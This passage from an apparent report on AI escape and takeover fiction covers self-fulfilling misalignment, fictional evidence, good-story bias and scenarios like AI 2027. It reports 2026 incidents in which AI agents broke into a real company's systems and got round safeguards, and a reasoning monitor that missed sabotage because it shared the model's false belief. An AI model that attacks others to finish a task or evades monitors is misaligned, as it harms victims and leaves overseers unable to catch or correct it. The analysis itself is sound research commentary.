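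Bad behaviour in a fictional scenario would be less worrying if models could reliably tell fiction from reality and behaved better once they knew the situation was real. Actors who play murderers go home peacefully, and a model that blackmails an invented engineer might likewise behave well in a real office. But the 2026 incidents show that neither condition is reliably met. The internal research model mistook the real internet for a copy, and Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew to be real. Models also sometimes mistake reality for a simulation outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing around it is real.

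In Anthropic's incidents, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 kept finding new ways around obstacles. This is more persistence than somebody might expect from an imitation, which a model could drop when the work became tedious.

A false belief can make a system harder to supervise. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, after reading the model's reasoning, the monitor also believed the environment was simulated. A model that openly planned to harm people would have been easier to catch.

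Other findings about the incidents are somewhat reassuring about the danger, whether or not the models had learned anything from novels. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four cases had goals beyond their assigned tasks, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. It also found that its newer blocking monitors would reliably have caught the behaviour.

### Should writers stop warning about AI?

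If models learn from what people write about AI, warnings could help bring about the behaviour they describe. Tice and colleagues call this "self-fulfilling misalignment", a term from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner. The objection applies to technical warnings as much as to novels, since a research paper on how an AI might deceive its developers also gives a model an example of deception.

The researchers' own results are a weak argument for avoiding the subject. Adding examples of good behaviour worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and the harm from extra bad examples was modest and, after further training, depended on when the models read them. Developers also choose their training data. If *2001* turns out to be bad for a model, its developer can leave out the film's plot summary, or add something better, far more easily than every author can avoid the subject. The researchers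 do see a case for filtering some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which might help a model work out when someone is watching, but this concern applies more to technical manuals than to novels.

Another reply is that science fiction writers may have been right. The essay *Rousseau with GPUs* argues that they "shone a light" on a conflict over power and autonomy that would exist without them, and that a model might reach the same conclusion by itself. This is plausible for some behaviour, such as resisting shutdown to finish a task. But it can't explain why a model's conduct changed with the name it was given, or improved after it read stories about calm and considerate machines. Both the situation and what the model has read seem to matter, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

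The essay also objects that a model which absorbs whatever it reads uses no judgement of its own when it absorbs a constitution, so Anthropic has only replaced one narrative with another. For somebody whose systems are at risk, that would be good enough if the new narrative reliably prevented attacks. It may not, because a model that has only learned a nicer role may drop it when a task becomes difficult, as Mythos 5 did with its stated view that attacking a real person was wrong.

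Writers who want to help don't have to make their machines dull or perfectly obedient. The texts that worked best for Tice and colleagues often described an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it. Such stories leave room for temptation and conflict, and they might also give human readers an example of things going well, which the students in Budapest lacked.

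## How can escape stories distort judgements of risk?

Escape stories can distort judgements of risk in opposite directions. A detailed plot can seem likelier than it is, and a real danger can seem silly because it sounds like a film. The reasons to expect these mistakes are mostly good, but there is less evidence about how often people make them. Critics also say that takeover stories distract people from the harm AI already does. Researchers have tested this claim more directly, and three large experiments found no consistent sign that the stories distract individual readers in this way.

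### Films as precedents

Generalising from fictional evidence means treating events in a story as if they were observations about the world. LessWrong, a discussion site, traces the term to a 2003 talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky complains that when he brings up advanced AI, the first reply is more often than not about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

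Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people treat a film like a report from another planet, similar to Earth, where somebody has already tried building a very smart AI and the result was a nuclear war. They then treat the war as a historical case that might or might not repeat itself here. He points out that they don't believe the films themselves, since nobody who had watched the *Terminator* films hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date given for the war. But a screenwriter chose the war, so it isn't evidence of what would happen if somebody built such an AI.

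Yudkowsky himself once made the mistake of treating fiction as evidence. In a discussion about an intelligence explosion, the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself, someone said that Vernor Vinge didn't seem to think connecting brains to computers would make people much cleverer, and cited a character in one of Vinge's novels. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending a fictional character's abilities.

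Yudkowsky argues that even a careful novelist can't write a forecast as a story, because a story has to follow one course of events. A forecaster can say "I don't know" or spread the probability over several outcomes. To show how this would read in a novel, he wrote a scene whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%.

He also argues that most of the work in answering a question about the future goes into finding the possibilities worth considering. He measures this work in bits, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds that something is true. If the scenario in *The Matrix* were so specific that the odds against it started at 2 to the power of 100 to one, 98 bits of evidence in its favour would reduce them to four to one, a 20% chance, and just five more bits would make it 89% likely. Somebody who opens a discussion with "*The Matrix*: yes or no?"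 has skipped nearly all of that work. The 100 bits are only an illustration, since nobody can count the bits in a film, but the example shows why a scenario doesn't deserve even odds just because it came to mind first.

Starting from a film also affects which questions people ask. *The Matrix* depicts a war between two sides, so people discuss who would win. They are less likely to ask how many kinds of AI people could build, or how much depends on developers' early choices.

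Yudkowsky's evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. He also relies on priming research, in which glimpsing a single word supposedly had a strong influence on people's estimates, but psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known results of that kind. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, pictures of Skynet and Ultron made no significant difference on their own. According to Vicsek and Pinter, students in the Budapest interviews typically used films to illustrate an idea or try out a thought, not to predict anything. A few people in the surveys plainly made the mistake Yudkowsky describes, but mentioning a film isn't enough to show that someone has made it.

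The best reply to Yudkowsky is that a story can be useful without being evidence. *Learning from counterfactuals*, an essay written partly in response to his, mentions what the writer Wei Dai calls "fictional insight", in which a story introduces an idea the reader hadn't considered. For example, Hogan's novel might lead someone to ask whether repeated tests could train a system to resist its testers. An engineer could then look for the answer in real training records, since the novel can't provide it.

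Yudkowsky thinks the most damaging effect of other people's stories is that they stop us from using our own imaginations. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) found nearly the opposite in an experiment that compared the harms people named with and without the help of stories. Without stories, people mostly named worse health, loss of a service and invasion of privacy. People who got a story named a wider range, and those who also discussed it named the widest, including cultural and political harms that nobody in the other groups mentioned.

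The researchers measured the spread of answers with Shannon entropy, which rises as answers are divided more evenly among more categories. It was 2.3 without a story, 2.9 with one and 3.7 with a story and discussion, equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types of harm. Much of the increase came with the discussion. However, these stories were about healthcare and were prepared for people asked to think about harms. A blockbuster that everyone already knows could still narrow people's thinking.

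### Good-story bias

A few years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a related problem, which he called good-story bias. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argues that if television, films and novels shape readers' sense of which futures are realistic, readers should suspect themselves of overestimating the probability of scenarios that make a good story, because those will seem more familiar. As an example, Bostrom asks when the reader last saw a film in which humankind suddenly went extinct, with no warning and no successors. He thinks this may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, though it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

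Bostrom recommends correcting our estimates by raising the probability of boring scenarios and lowering that of dramatic ones. He says the net effect might be to raise the total probability of a catastrophe, because people have been ignoring the dull ones. His list of disasters includes "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value. Such a future would be as hard to film as a slow loss of control.

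Bostrom presents the bias as a supposition and calls the psychology of risk perception "messy". The German survey by Brauner and colleagues offers a rough test. The bias concerns how far people overestimate an outcome, so it is compatible with the survey's finding that the public thought surveillance and job losses far more likely than the destruction of humanity. On the 200-point scale, the public rated the destruction of humanity 56 points higher than the experts did, and AI consciousness 41 points higher. It rated surveillance and job losses slightly lower than the experts did, by 6 and 11 points.

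Bostrom would expect that pattern, but it isn't proof. Academics who work on AI may underestimate its dangers, and the public may distrust AI companies for reasons unrelated to films.

Knowing that an event would make a good film is a reason to expect it less only if the sole reason for expecting it is that it feels realistic. Once there is other evidence, the event's entertainment value doesn't matter. For example, hundreds of AI agents have broken into another company's computers, which would also make a decent thriller.

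### Five steps and ten routes

Two invented examples show how a good plot can mislead both people who believe it and people who refute it. The numbers in them are not estimates of real risks.

An escape story might have five steps: a company builds a very capable agent, the agent gets out of its sandbox, it copies itself to other computers, nobody notices in time, and by then nobody can shut it down. If each step is 70% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 17% chance of coming true as told (0.7 multiplied by itself five times), even though every step is more likely than not.

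Adding a sixth step, also 70% likely, in which the agent hides in a hospital's computers and nobody dares to cut the power, lowers the probability to 12%. Yet the longer version may feel more convincing because it explains why people couldn't pull the plug. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a detailed story more likely than the same story with fewer details. Yudkowsky adds that a short label can hide how many assumptions a story contains, so "Skynet" sounds like one claim.

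Sceptics use the same arithmetic when they object that a catastrophe would require a long series of conditions, and that the failure of any one would prevent it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) report this objection in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about AI. They reply that AI is already harmful and will become more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated, which doesn't really address the objection.

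The sceptic's numbers are worth checking, because people often judge each step separately when they should estimate how likely it is after the earlier ones. An agent that has already escaped and copied itself is probably good at avoiding detection, so the later steps should become more likely. If the first of five steps is 70% likely and each of the other four is 95% likely once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has a 57% chance of happening.

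The second example has ten independent routes to a bad outcome, each with a 2% chance. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 18%. If one route is the plot of *The Terminator* and somebody proves it impossible, the chance that at least one of the other nine happens is still about 17%.

This result depends on the routes being independent. If all ten relied on the same condition and could only happen together, the total would be 2%, and ruling out that condition would rule out all of them. An objection to an assumption that many scenarios share should therefore lower the estimated risk much more than an objection to one film.

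*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses the objection that people would have many chances to intervene in any such scenario. They could decline to build a dangerous system, keep it away from weapons or switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether humans wouldn't notice that such a machine was trying to wipe them out and then turn off the computers.

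Swoboda and colleagues accept that choices made before anybody builds a superintelligence could prevent disaster. They doubt that later checkpoints would work, because a system that far exceeded human abilities could probably manipulate people or get resources by itself. The July incident is relevant to both halves of Schmidt's question. People did turn the agents off once they understood what was happening, but OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents had attacked another company. Those agents were far from superintelligent, so the incident doesn't show whether people could shut down a much more capable system.

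### What an incident should change

People can learn more from an incident like the one in July by taking one claim at a time and asking how much more likely the incident would be if that claim were true. Instead, they often ask whether the incident proves the films right.

Suppose somebody initially gives a 10% chance to the claim that agents cross limits when that helps with the task. Suppose also that an incident like July's has a 60% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. These numbers are invented too. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, the claim is true in 100, and the incident happens in 60 of those. The claim is false in the other 900, and the incident happens in 90 of those. The claim is therefore true in 60 of the 150 worlds where the incident happens, so one incident should raise this person's belief from 10% to 40%.

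Now take the claim that machines become hostile to people. Suppose it starts with a 5% probability, and the incident has a 20% chance of happening whether or not the claim is true. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the incident happens in 10 of the 50 where the claim is true and in 190 of the 950 where it is false. The claim is therefore true in 10 of the 200 worlds where the incident happens, which is still 5%, so the incident is no reason to believe the claim more than before, even if it is frightening.

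"Skynet" combines the two claims, which makes it a bad name for what people should learn from the incident. Someone who treats them as a single idea may become more convinced of both than the incident justifies. Someone else may notice that the agents weren't hostile and wrongly conclude that there was nothing to learn.

Serious disagreements are often about the numbers in the calculation. Critics of OpenAI's security can reasonably argue that such an incident was quite likely anyway, because the tasks were impossible, safeguards were disabled and the software store was badly protected. That is a much better argument than pointing out that the agents didn't look like robots in films. If the incident had a 30% chance of happening even if the claim is false, belief in the claim should rise only from 10% to 18%.

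Repeated incidents can also mislead people when they share causes. If a second incident were fully independent and had the same probabilities as the first, it would raise the belief from 40% to 80%. But several of the incidents disclosed in 2026 involved related models from one developer in similar hacking tests, so treating each as entirely new evidence would count some of the same causes more than once.

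### Dismissing a danger because it sounds like a film

An essay on Flux says the risk of AIs destroying civilisation is low, "be they Skynet or Lemony Snicket" (the pen name of a children's author). It argues that there is no obvious path from models that predict the next word, sound or pixel to an AI that could form a hostile intent or get around every attempt to contain it. But forming a hostile intent and getting around containment are separate abilities. The July agents got around some serious attempts to contain them, though not all, and showed no sign of hostile intent.

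A danger's resemblance to a film plot is not good evidence for or against it. People wrote stories about travelling to the Moon for centuries before anyone went, and the stories didn't make the journey any more or less feasible. When someone dismisses a risk as science fiction, the useful reply is to ask which step in the scenario can't happen.

People can also dismiss the danger more politely, as students in Budapest did when they placed it a century or more away. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy discuss a well-known comparison of worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. They quote the reply that companies are already putting huge resources into more capable AI, so a closer comparison would be planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

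Eden complains that some critics attributed film plots to researchers who had tried to distance themselves from those plots. An American think tank called the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk "fear-mongering luddites". The confusion wasn't entirely the critics' fault, because scientists and philosophers, including Hawking, had used films to explain what they meant, as Eden acknowledges.

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called warnings of human extinction fearmongering. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argued in response that such dismissals break a basic rule of safety. Under this rule, the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow the rule when they treat many patients with chest pain as if they might be having a heart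 attack, knowing that most will turn out to be fine.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that its rubber seals might fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about one in 100. Price suggests the rate for commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten the whole species. Dismissing the concern therefore requires a much stronger case than investigating it.

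One objection is that this rule lets in too much, because any screenwriter can invent a disaster terrible enough to demand attention. Price answers that people should rely on experts to decide which warnings are credible, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Relying on experts excludes scenarios that are supported only by a film.

Experts disagree too much to settle how worried people should be. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the leading computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun differ so widely about the danger that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. Price's rule is a good reason to investigate unlikely disasters, but it doesn't determine how much money each one deserves.

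### Why researchers stress indifference

Researchers mostly worry that machines will be indifferent to people, as in the paperclip thought experiment. Swoboda and colleagues repeat Stuart Russell's comparison with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food. If the danger were that machines might come to hate people, sceptics could easily reply that nobody has shown that a machine can hate.

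Eden calls the expectation that human traits will suddenly appear in a machine an anthropomorphic bias. This bias affects where people look for trouble. Someone who fears malice might watch for threats, or relax because a system is courteous, while someone who fears indifference would check what the system is trying to achieve, what it has permission to do and what happens when a limit gets in its way. In July, looking for hostility would have revealed nothing, but checking whether the agents could write to the software store would have revealed a great deal.

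However, "indifference" doesn't perfectly describe the 2026 incidents, because models that could recognise an attack as harmful or out of bounds often carried it out anyway. Emphasising indifferent machines can also draw attention away from people, who could use a perfectly obedient machine to cause a catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues describe accidents and misuse as a separate path to catastrophe, for example if AI made it easier for a small group to build a biological weapon.

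### Do takeover stories distract people from present harms?

Many researchers who study AI's effects on society think that stories of machine takeover draw attention away from people AI is already harming. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told El País that focusing on such a dramatic idea "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Timnit Gebru, who studies the harms of current AI systems, has questioned the credibility of people who invest in AI and then warn of its dangers. The Flux essay compares AI companies that raise the alarm about their own technology to Dr Frankenstein holding the pitchfork, and suggests that they find it cheaper to warn about a hypothetical threat than to fix a present one.

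Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024), in *Strong and weak AI narratives*, set out the most developed version of this argument. They define strong narratives as accounts that give AI human or superhuman faculties, such as consciousness or general intelligence, and weak narratives as accounts of existing systems and what they do. Bory and colleagues say strong narratives dominate science fiction and get too much space in news and politics. They fear that talk of losing control will derail debate about bias, fake images and the use of artists' work without permission. They also object to longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority, because it may divert money from people who are suffering now.

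Some AI experts share the concern about attention. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one interviewee said that superintelligence is easy to talk about because books on it contain wonderful stories, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. This resembles Bostrom's good-story bias, but concerns what people discuss instead of what they believe. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords similarly said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

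The policy documents that Bory and colleagues examine don't support their fear very well. The documents often frame AI in sweeping terms. For example, a draft European Parliament report suggested thinking of AI as a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire. But the rules themselves usually cover existing uses. The European Union's AI Act lists education, biometrics and border control among its high-risk areas. The sweeping language apparently didn't prevent politicians from writing practical rules, although they might have written better ones without it.

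The division into strong and weak narratives is also out of date. It groups loss of control with consciousness and superintelligence as things that don't exist yet. But the July break-in was a loss of control involving existing software and a real victim. An article about it would fit the definition of a weak narrative while raising the fear that Bory and colleagues associate with strong ones.

### Three experiments on distraction

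Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about current problems. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. All participants in the first and third experiments were American, while the second had equal numbers of Americans and Britons.

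Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on a single topic, either the existential risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI, and the fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

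The warnings raised concern about catastrophe. People who had read them rated AI's capability to cause existential harm higher than people who had read nothing, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. If the warnings had also distracted readers from immediate harms, readers should have rated those harms lower. The table compares their ratings of immediate harms with those of people who had read nothing.

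| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | not reported | not reported | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | not reported | -0.42 | +0.11 |

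Six of the seven differences are increases, but only the first, +0.18, is statistically significant after adjusting for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. The one fall, in the second experiment, has an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. It is weak evidence of distraction, because the third experiment, which was larger, repeated the question about impact and found no significant difference.

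Hoes and Gilardi write in their article that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, a more cautious claim than the one in their title. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. That is a fair reading, because the results are good evidence against a large effect on readers but don't exclude a small one.

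Even people who had just read about catastrophe remained more worried about immediate harms, which they thought AI was more capable of causing and more likely to cause. Participants in the third experiment rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is surprising if they took human extinction literally. Perhaps some didn't, or perhaps a ten-point scale leaves too little room to rate extinction far above a serious problem like mass unemployment.

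The experiments are less informative about films, because participants read only five headlines and answered straight afterwards. A lifetime of *Terminator* references might have effects that a few headlines can't. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas newspapers and parliaments have limited space and time and must choose which dangers to address. Similarly, someone can remain just as worried about biased hiring software but spend their time discussing Skynet.

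### Attention in institutions

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says the experiments weigh against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that talk of extinction was drawing political attention away from AI's current problems, and found few. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. They also cite a 2023 analysis which found that, as talk of extinction increased, AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding and searches for AI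 ethics held steady or grew.

These examples show that politicians can deal with both kinds of risk, but they don't show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. He therefore isn't a neutral judge of whether such campaigns do harm. The paper concedes that some choices involve a trade-off. For example, cleaning bias and abuse out of training data might be a priority for somebody worried about current AI but nearly useless to somebody worried about extinction.

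Both sides may also overestimate how much the warnings accomplish. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who include staff of campaigning and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see how they fit into the story. They say concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who want the public to care about losing control have their own reason to talk less about extinction.

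The choice between present and future harms can also leave people out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither side adequately describes the dangers for poorer countries, and mentions the misinformation campaigns in Kenya before large language models arrived. Those campaigns were a present harm, but they happened far from where most of the arguments about distraction take place.

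## Can stories help people and governments prepare?

Stories can help people prepare for a danger, mainly by getting someone in authority to ask about it. In the best-documented case, a president watched a film about a hacker and asked his top general whether it could happen. Experts had known for years that it could. Two later examples, President Biden's viewing of a *Mission: Impossible* film and General Selva's "Terminator conundrum", are much weaker evidence that films change policy.

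There are good reasons to expect fiction to help. Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher who wrote a story about an AI takeover, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon* that people struggle to believe in a danger until they can picture it. Familiar stories also give people a shared vocabulary. Kellman and Bahr note that American officials use terms from *The Terminator* to discuss the ethics of military AI because nearly everyone recognises them.

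Writers also have to be specific when they plot a story. Someone can argue, without explaining how, that an outsider might get into a military computer, but a screenwriter has to decide what the intruder types. The *WarGames* screenwriters came across a real weakness this way.

### *WarGames* and the first directive on hacking

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new computer games dials into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. The computer can't tell a simulated nuclear war from a real one and tries to launch the missiles itself.

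Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructs the effect of *WarGames* on Washington from interviews and documents in the Reagan Library. Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about nuclear arms talks, he described the plot in detail to his advisers and 16 members of Congress, some of whom tried not to smile. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey told him a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think".

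Fifteen months of memos and studies followed. Reagan signed the resulting directive, NSDD-145, on 17 September 1984, according to an extract from Kaplan's book posted on the Barnes & Noble website. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) calls it the first White House policy directive on hacking. The directive warned that foreign powers were already breaking into the new machines that government agencies and companies were buying.

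The film clearly influenced the directive's timing, but its content came from other sources. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer network that people used from unprotected locations. The directive's main author, Donald Latham, had been an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA). He knew that the agency had long been hacking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and that those countries could one day do the same to the United States.

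Ware had also helped with the film. Its writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had heard of a program that dialled every number in an area code until another computer answered, but they doubted that the military would leave a computer connected to a public telephone line. They asked Ware, who had helped design software for NORAD's real computer. He told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. Ware's warning therefore reached the president through the film, 16 years after he first put it in a paper.

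Kaplan can trace each step from the screening to the directive, which is rare for a claim about a film's influence. Without the film, a serious break-in might have led another official to ask the same question a year or two later.

The part of the plot that makes *WarGames* an AI escape story seems to have had no influence. Reagan asked about people breaking into computers, and the directive addressed that threat. The film also did not help the government decide who should protect computers. The directive gave the job to the NSA, even for business and personal computers, although the agency was barred from spying on Americans. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected and got Congress to pass a law overriding the directive.

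### *Mission: Impossible* and Biden's order

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required leading developers to share safety test results with the government and covered the labelling of AI-generated content, privacy and workers' rights. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*, reported that Biden had recently watched a film at Camp David, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him, said that if Biden wasn't already concerned about the dangers of AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

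Reed's remark implies that Biden was already worried before he saw the film. Two days later, Fortune (2023) quoted the same remark but made the stronger claim that the film "helped inspire Biden to sign" the order, without giving any new evidence.

Boak and O'Brien list many other influences. Biden's science advisers and his cabinet had each discussed AI at two meetings. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a person's voice from a three-second recording. They link his interest in labelling AI-generated content to fakes like these. In June, before the film reached cinemas, he told civil society advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed because the subject was important. Labour and civil rights groups were also pressing the White House to deal with harm AI was already doing.

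The film may have made Biden more worried, but there is no sign that it changed what the order said or when he signed it. Reagan asked Vessey a question that somebody then had to answer, but no similar question from Biden has come to light. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### The "Terminator conundrum"

General Paul Selva used his phrase to raise a question he thought the military and the public needed to discuss. Garamone's *Vice Chairman*, the official account of Selva's 2016 speech at the Brookings Institution, reports that he asked what would happen when a machine "can inflict mortal harm and is powered by artificial intelligence", and how anyone would know what was in its mind.

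The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, date from 21 November 2012, more than three years before the speech, and their vocabulary was very different. An excerpt published by the Federation of American Scientists discusses "unintended engagements", in which a weapon harms people or things that its operators didn't mean to attack, and mentions causes such as jamming, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield.

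Selva said in August 2016 that the military would not build tools that "absolve humans of the decision to inflict violence on the enemy", and called this "a fairly bright line" (Garamone, 2016). The written rules were less absolute. When the Pentagon revised them in 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). It sets requirements that autonomous weapons must meet. Someone who knew only Selva's speeches might have thought the United States had ruled such weapons out.

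Selva also used the films to reassure people. In 2017 he compared general AI to the T-1000, the shape-shifting assassin in *Terminator 2*, and distinguished it from narrow AI, which learns one task. C4ISRNET (2017) reported that the military wasn't interested in general AI. The distinction is useful, but a narrow system can still choose the wrong target. Three months later he told senators that the military should keep its ethical rules or risk unleashing "a set of robots that we don't know how to control", as International Business Times' *Sentient killer robots could go rogue, warns top US general* reported. The headline added "sentient", which isn't in the quotation.

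There is no evidence that Selva's phrase changed the policy or brought it forward. It made the subject easier to discuss, but the important questions now concern less cinematic problems. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. This put the directive on a fixed schedule for the first time, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The order also called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and whether adversaries might trick hastily fielded weapons into killing civilians. He noted that the existing reviews of weapons check, among other things, that people can stop a weapon once it is operating.

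*Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover software that links the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The image of a robot assassin is a poor guide to that kind of software. Ten years of talk about the Terminator also haven't made the military noticeably more hesitant about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has given officials near-term deadlines for it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

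### Futures that governments already believe in

Imagined futures can also influence governments without a film. The scholar Sheila Jasanoff uses the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for shared visions of a desirable future that institutions support and that people expect science and technology to deliver. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts about AI. In one, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of extinction and calls for international limits or a halt. In another, the investor Marc Andreessen promises abundance and treats regulation as an obstacle. In the third, the Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on justice for marginalised communities and their right to refuse harmful systems.

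Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such visions make AI's course seem fixed, which narrows the choices governments consider. This is persuasive for the first two texts, but by their own account the third presents AI as something people can reshape or reject. They also read only one text from each camp and didn't trace any of them to a government decision, so they show how a vision could narrow the options but not that one did. Escape stories can also be used against critics of technology, as in Andreessen's manifesto, which associates those critics with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* in order to dismiss them.

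A study by Bareis and Katzenbach suggests how a vision of AI can steer policy. They examined policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four countries described AI as inevitable and disruptive. They argue that governments find such visions hard to abandon because they want a return on the money they have already invested. If so, the most influential story about AI in government may be one of national progress, since it has government money behind it and stories about escaping AI usually don't.

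### Scenarios with dates

Some AI researchers have written takeover stories as planned scenarios, which are fictional accounts that explore or test a forecast and state their assumptions. The best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows an invented company called OpenBrain as it uses AI to speed up its own research. In one ending, the race between developers continues and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, people slow down and keep control.

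Unlike most novelists, Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal in *AI 2027* is "predictive accuracy". They found claims about the future frustratingly vague, so they gave theirs dates and figures, drawing on trends, war games and comments from experts. Readers can therefore check the predictions, for example by comparing a company's revenue with the predicted figure. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time without aiming for a particular ending, then discarded the first version and started again. They also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

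Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* (2025) also gives dates, but Clymer opens it by saying it is "not a prediction". Clymer calls it a "worst nightmare" and places it between a forecast and pure fantasy. In the accompanying interview, Clymer put the chance of a takeover at about 40% and the chance of AI that could broadly compete with humans within a year at about 30%. The story assumes very fast progress, so even its starting point was less likely than not by Clymer's estimate.

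Some of the story's steps can still be checked. In the story, AI is writing almost all the code at a leading company by October 2025. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told a Senate subcommittee that this had since become true of companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. The story also predicts that a model released in late 2025 could replace about a fifth of knowledge workers, but this did not happen on that schedule.

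Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a story in the middle of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) about an AI called Sable that escapes its developer's control and eventually causes human extinction. They predict the ending but not the particular events that lead to it. They compare this to playing chess against a far stronger program, where you can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat you. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's old complaint about people who treat stories as evidence. But it means that mistakes in the story wouldn't count against the book's conclusion, which has to rest on the arguments around it.

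### How *AI 2027* has fared

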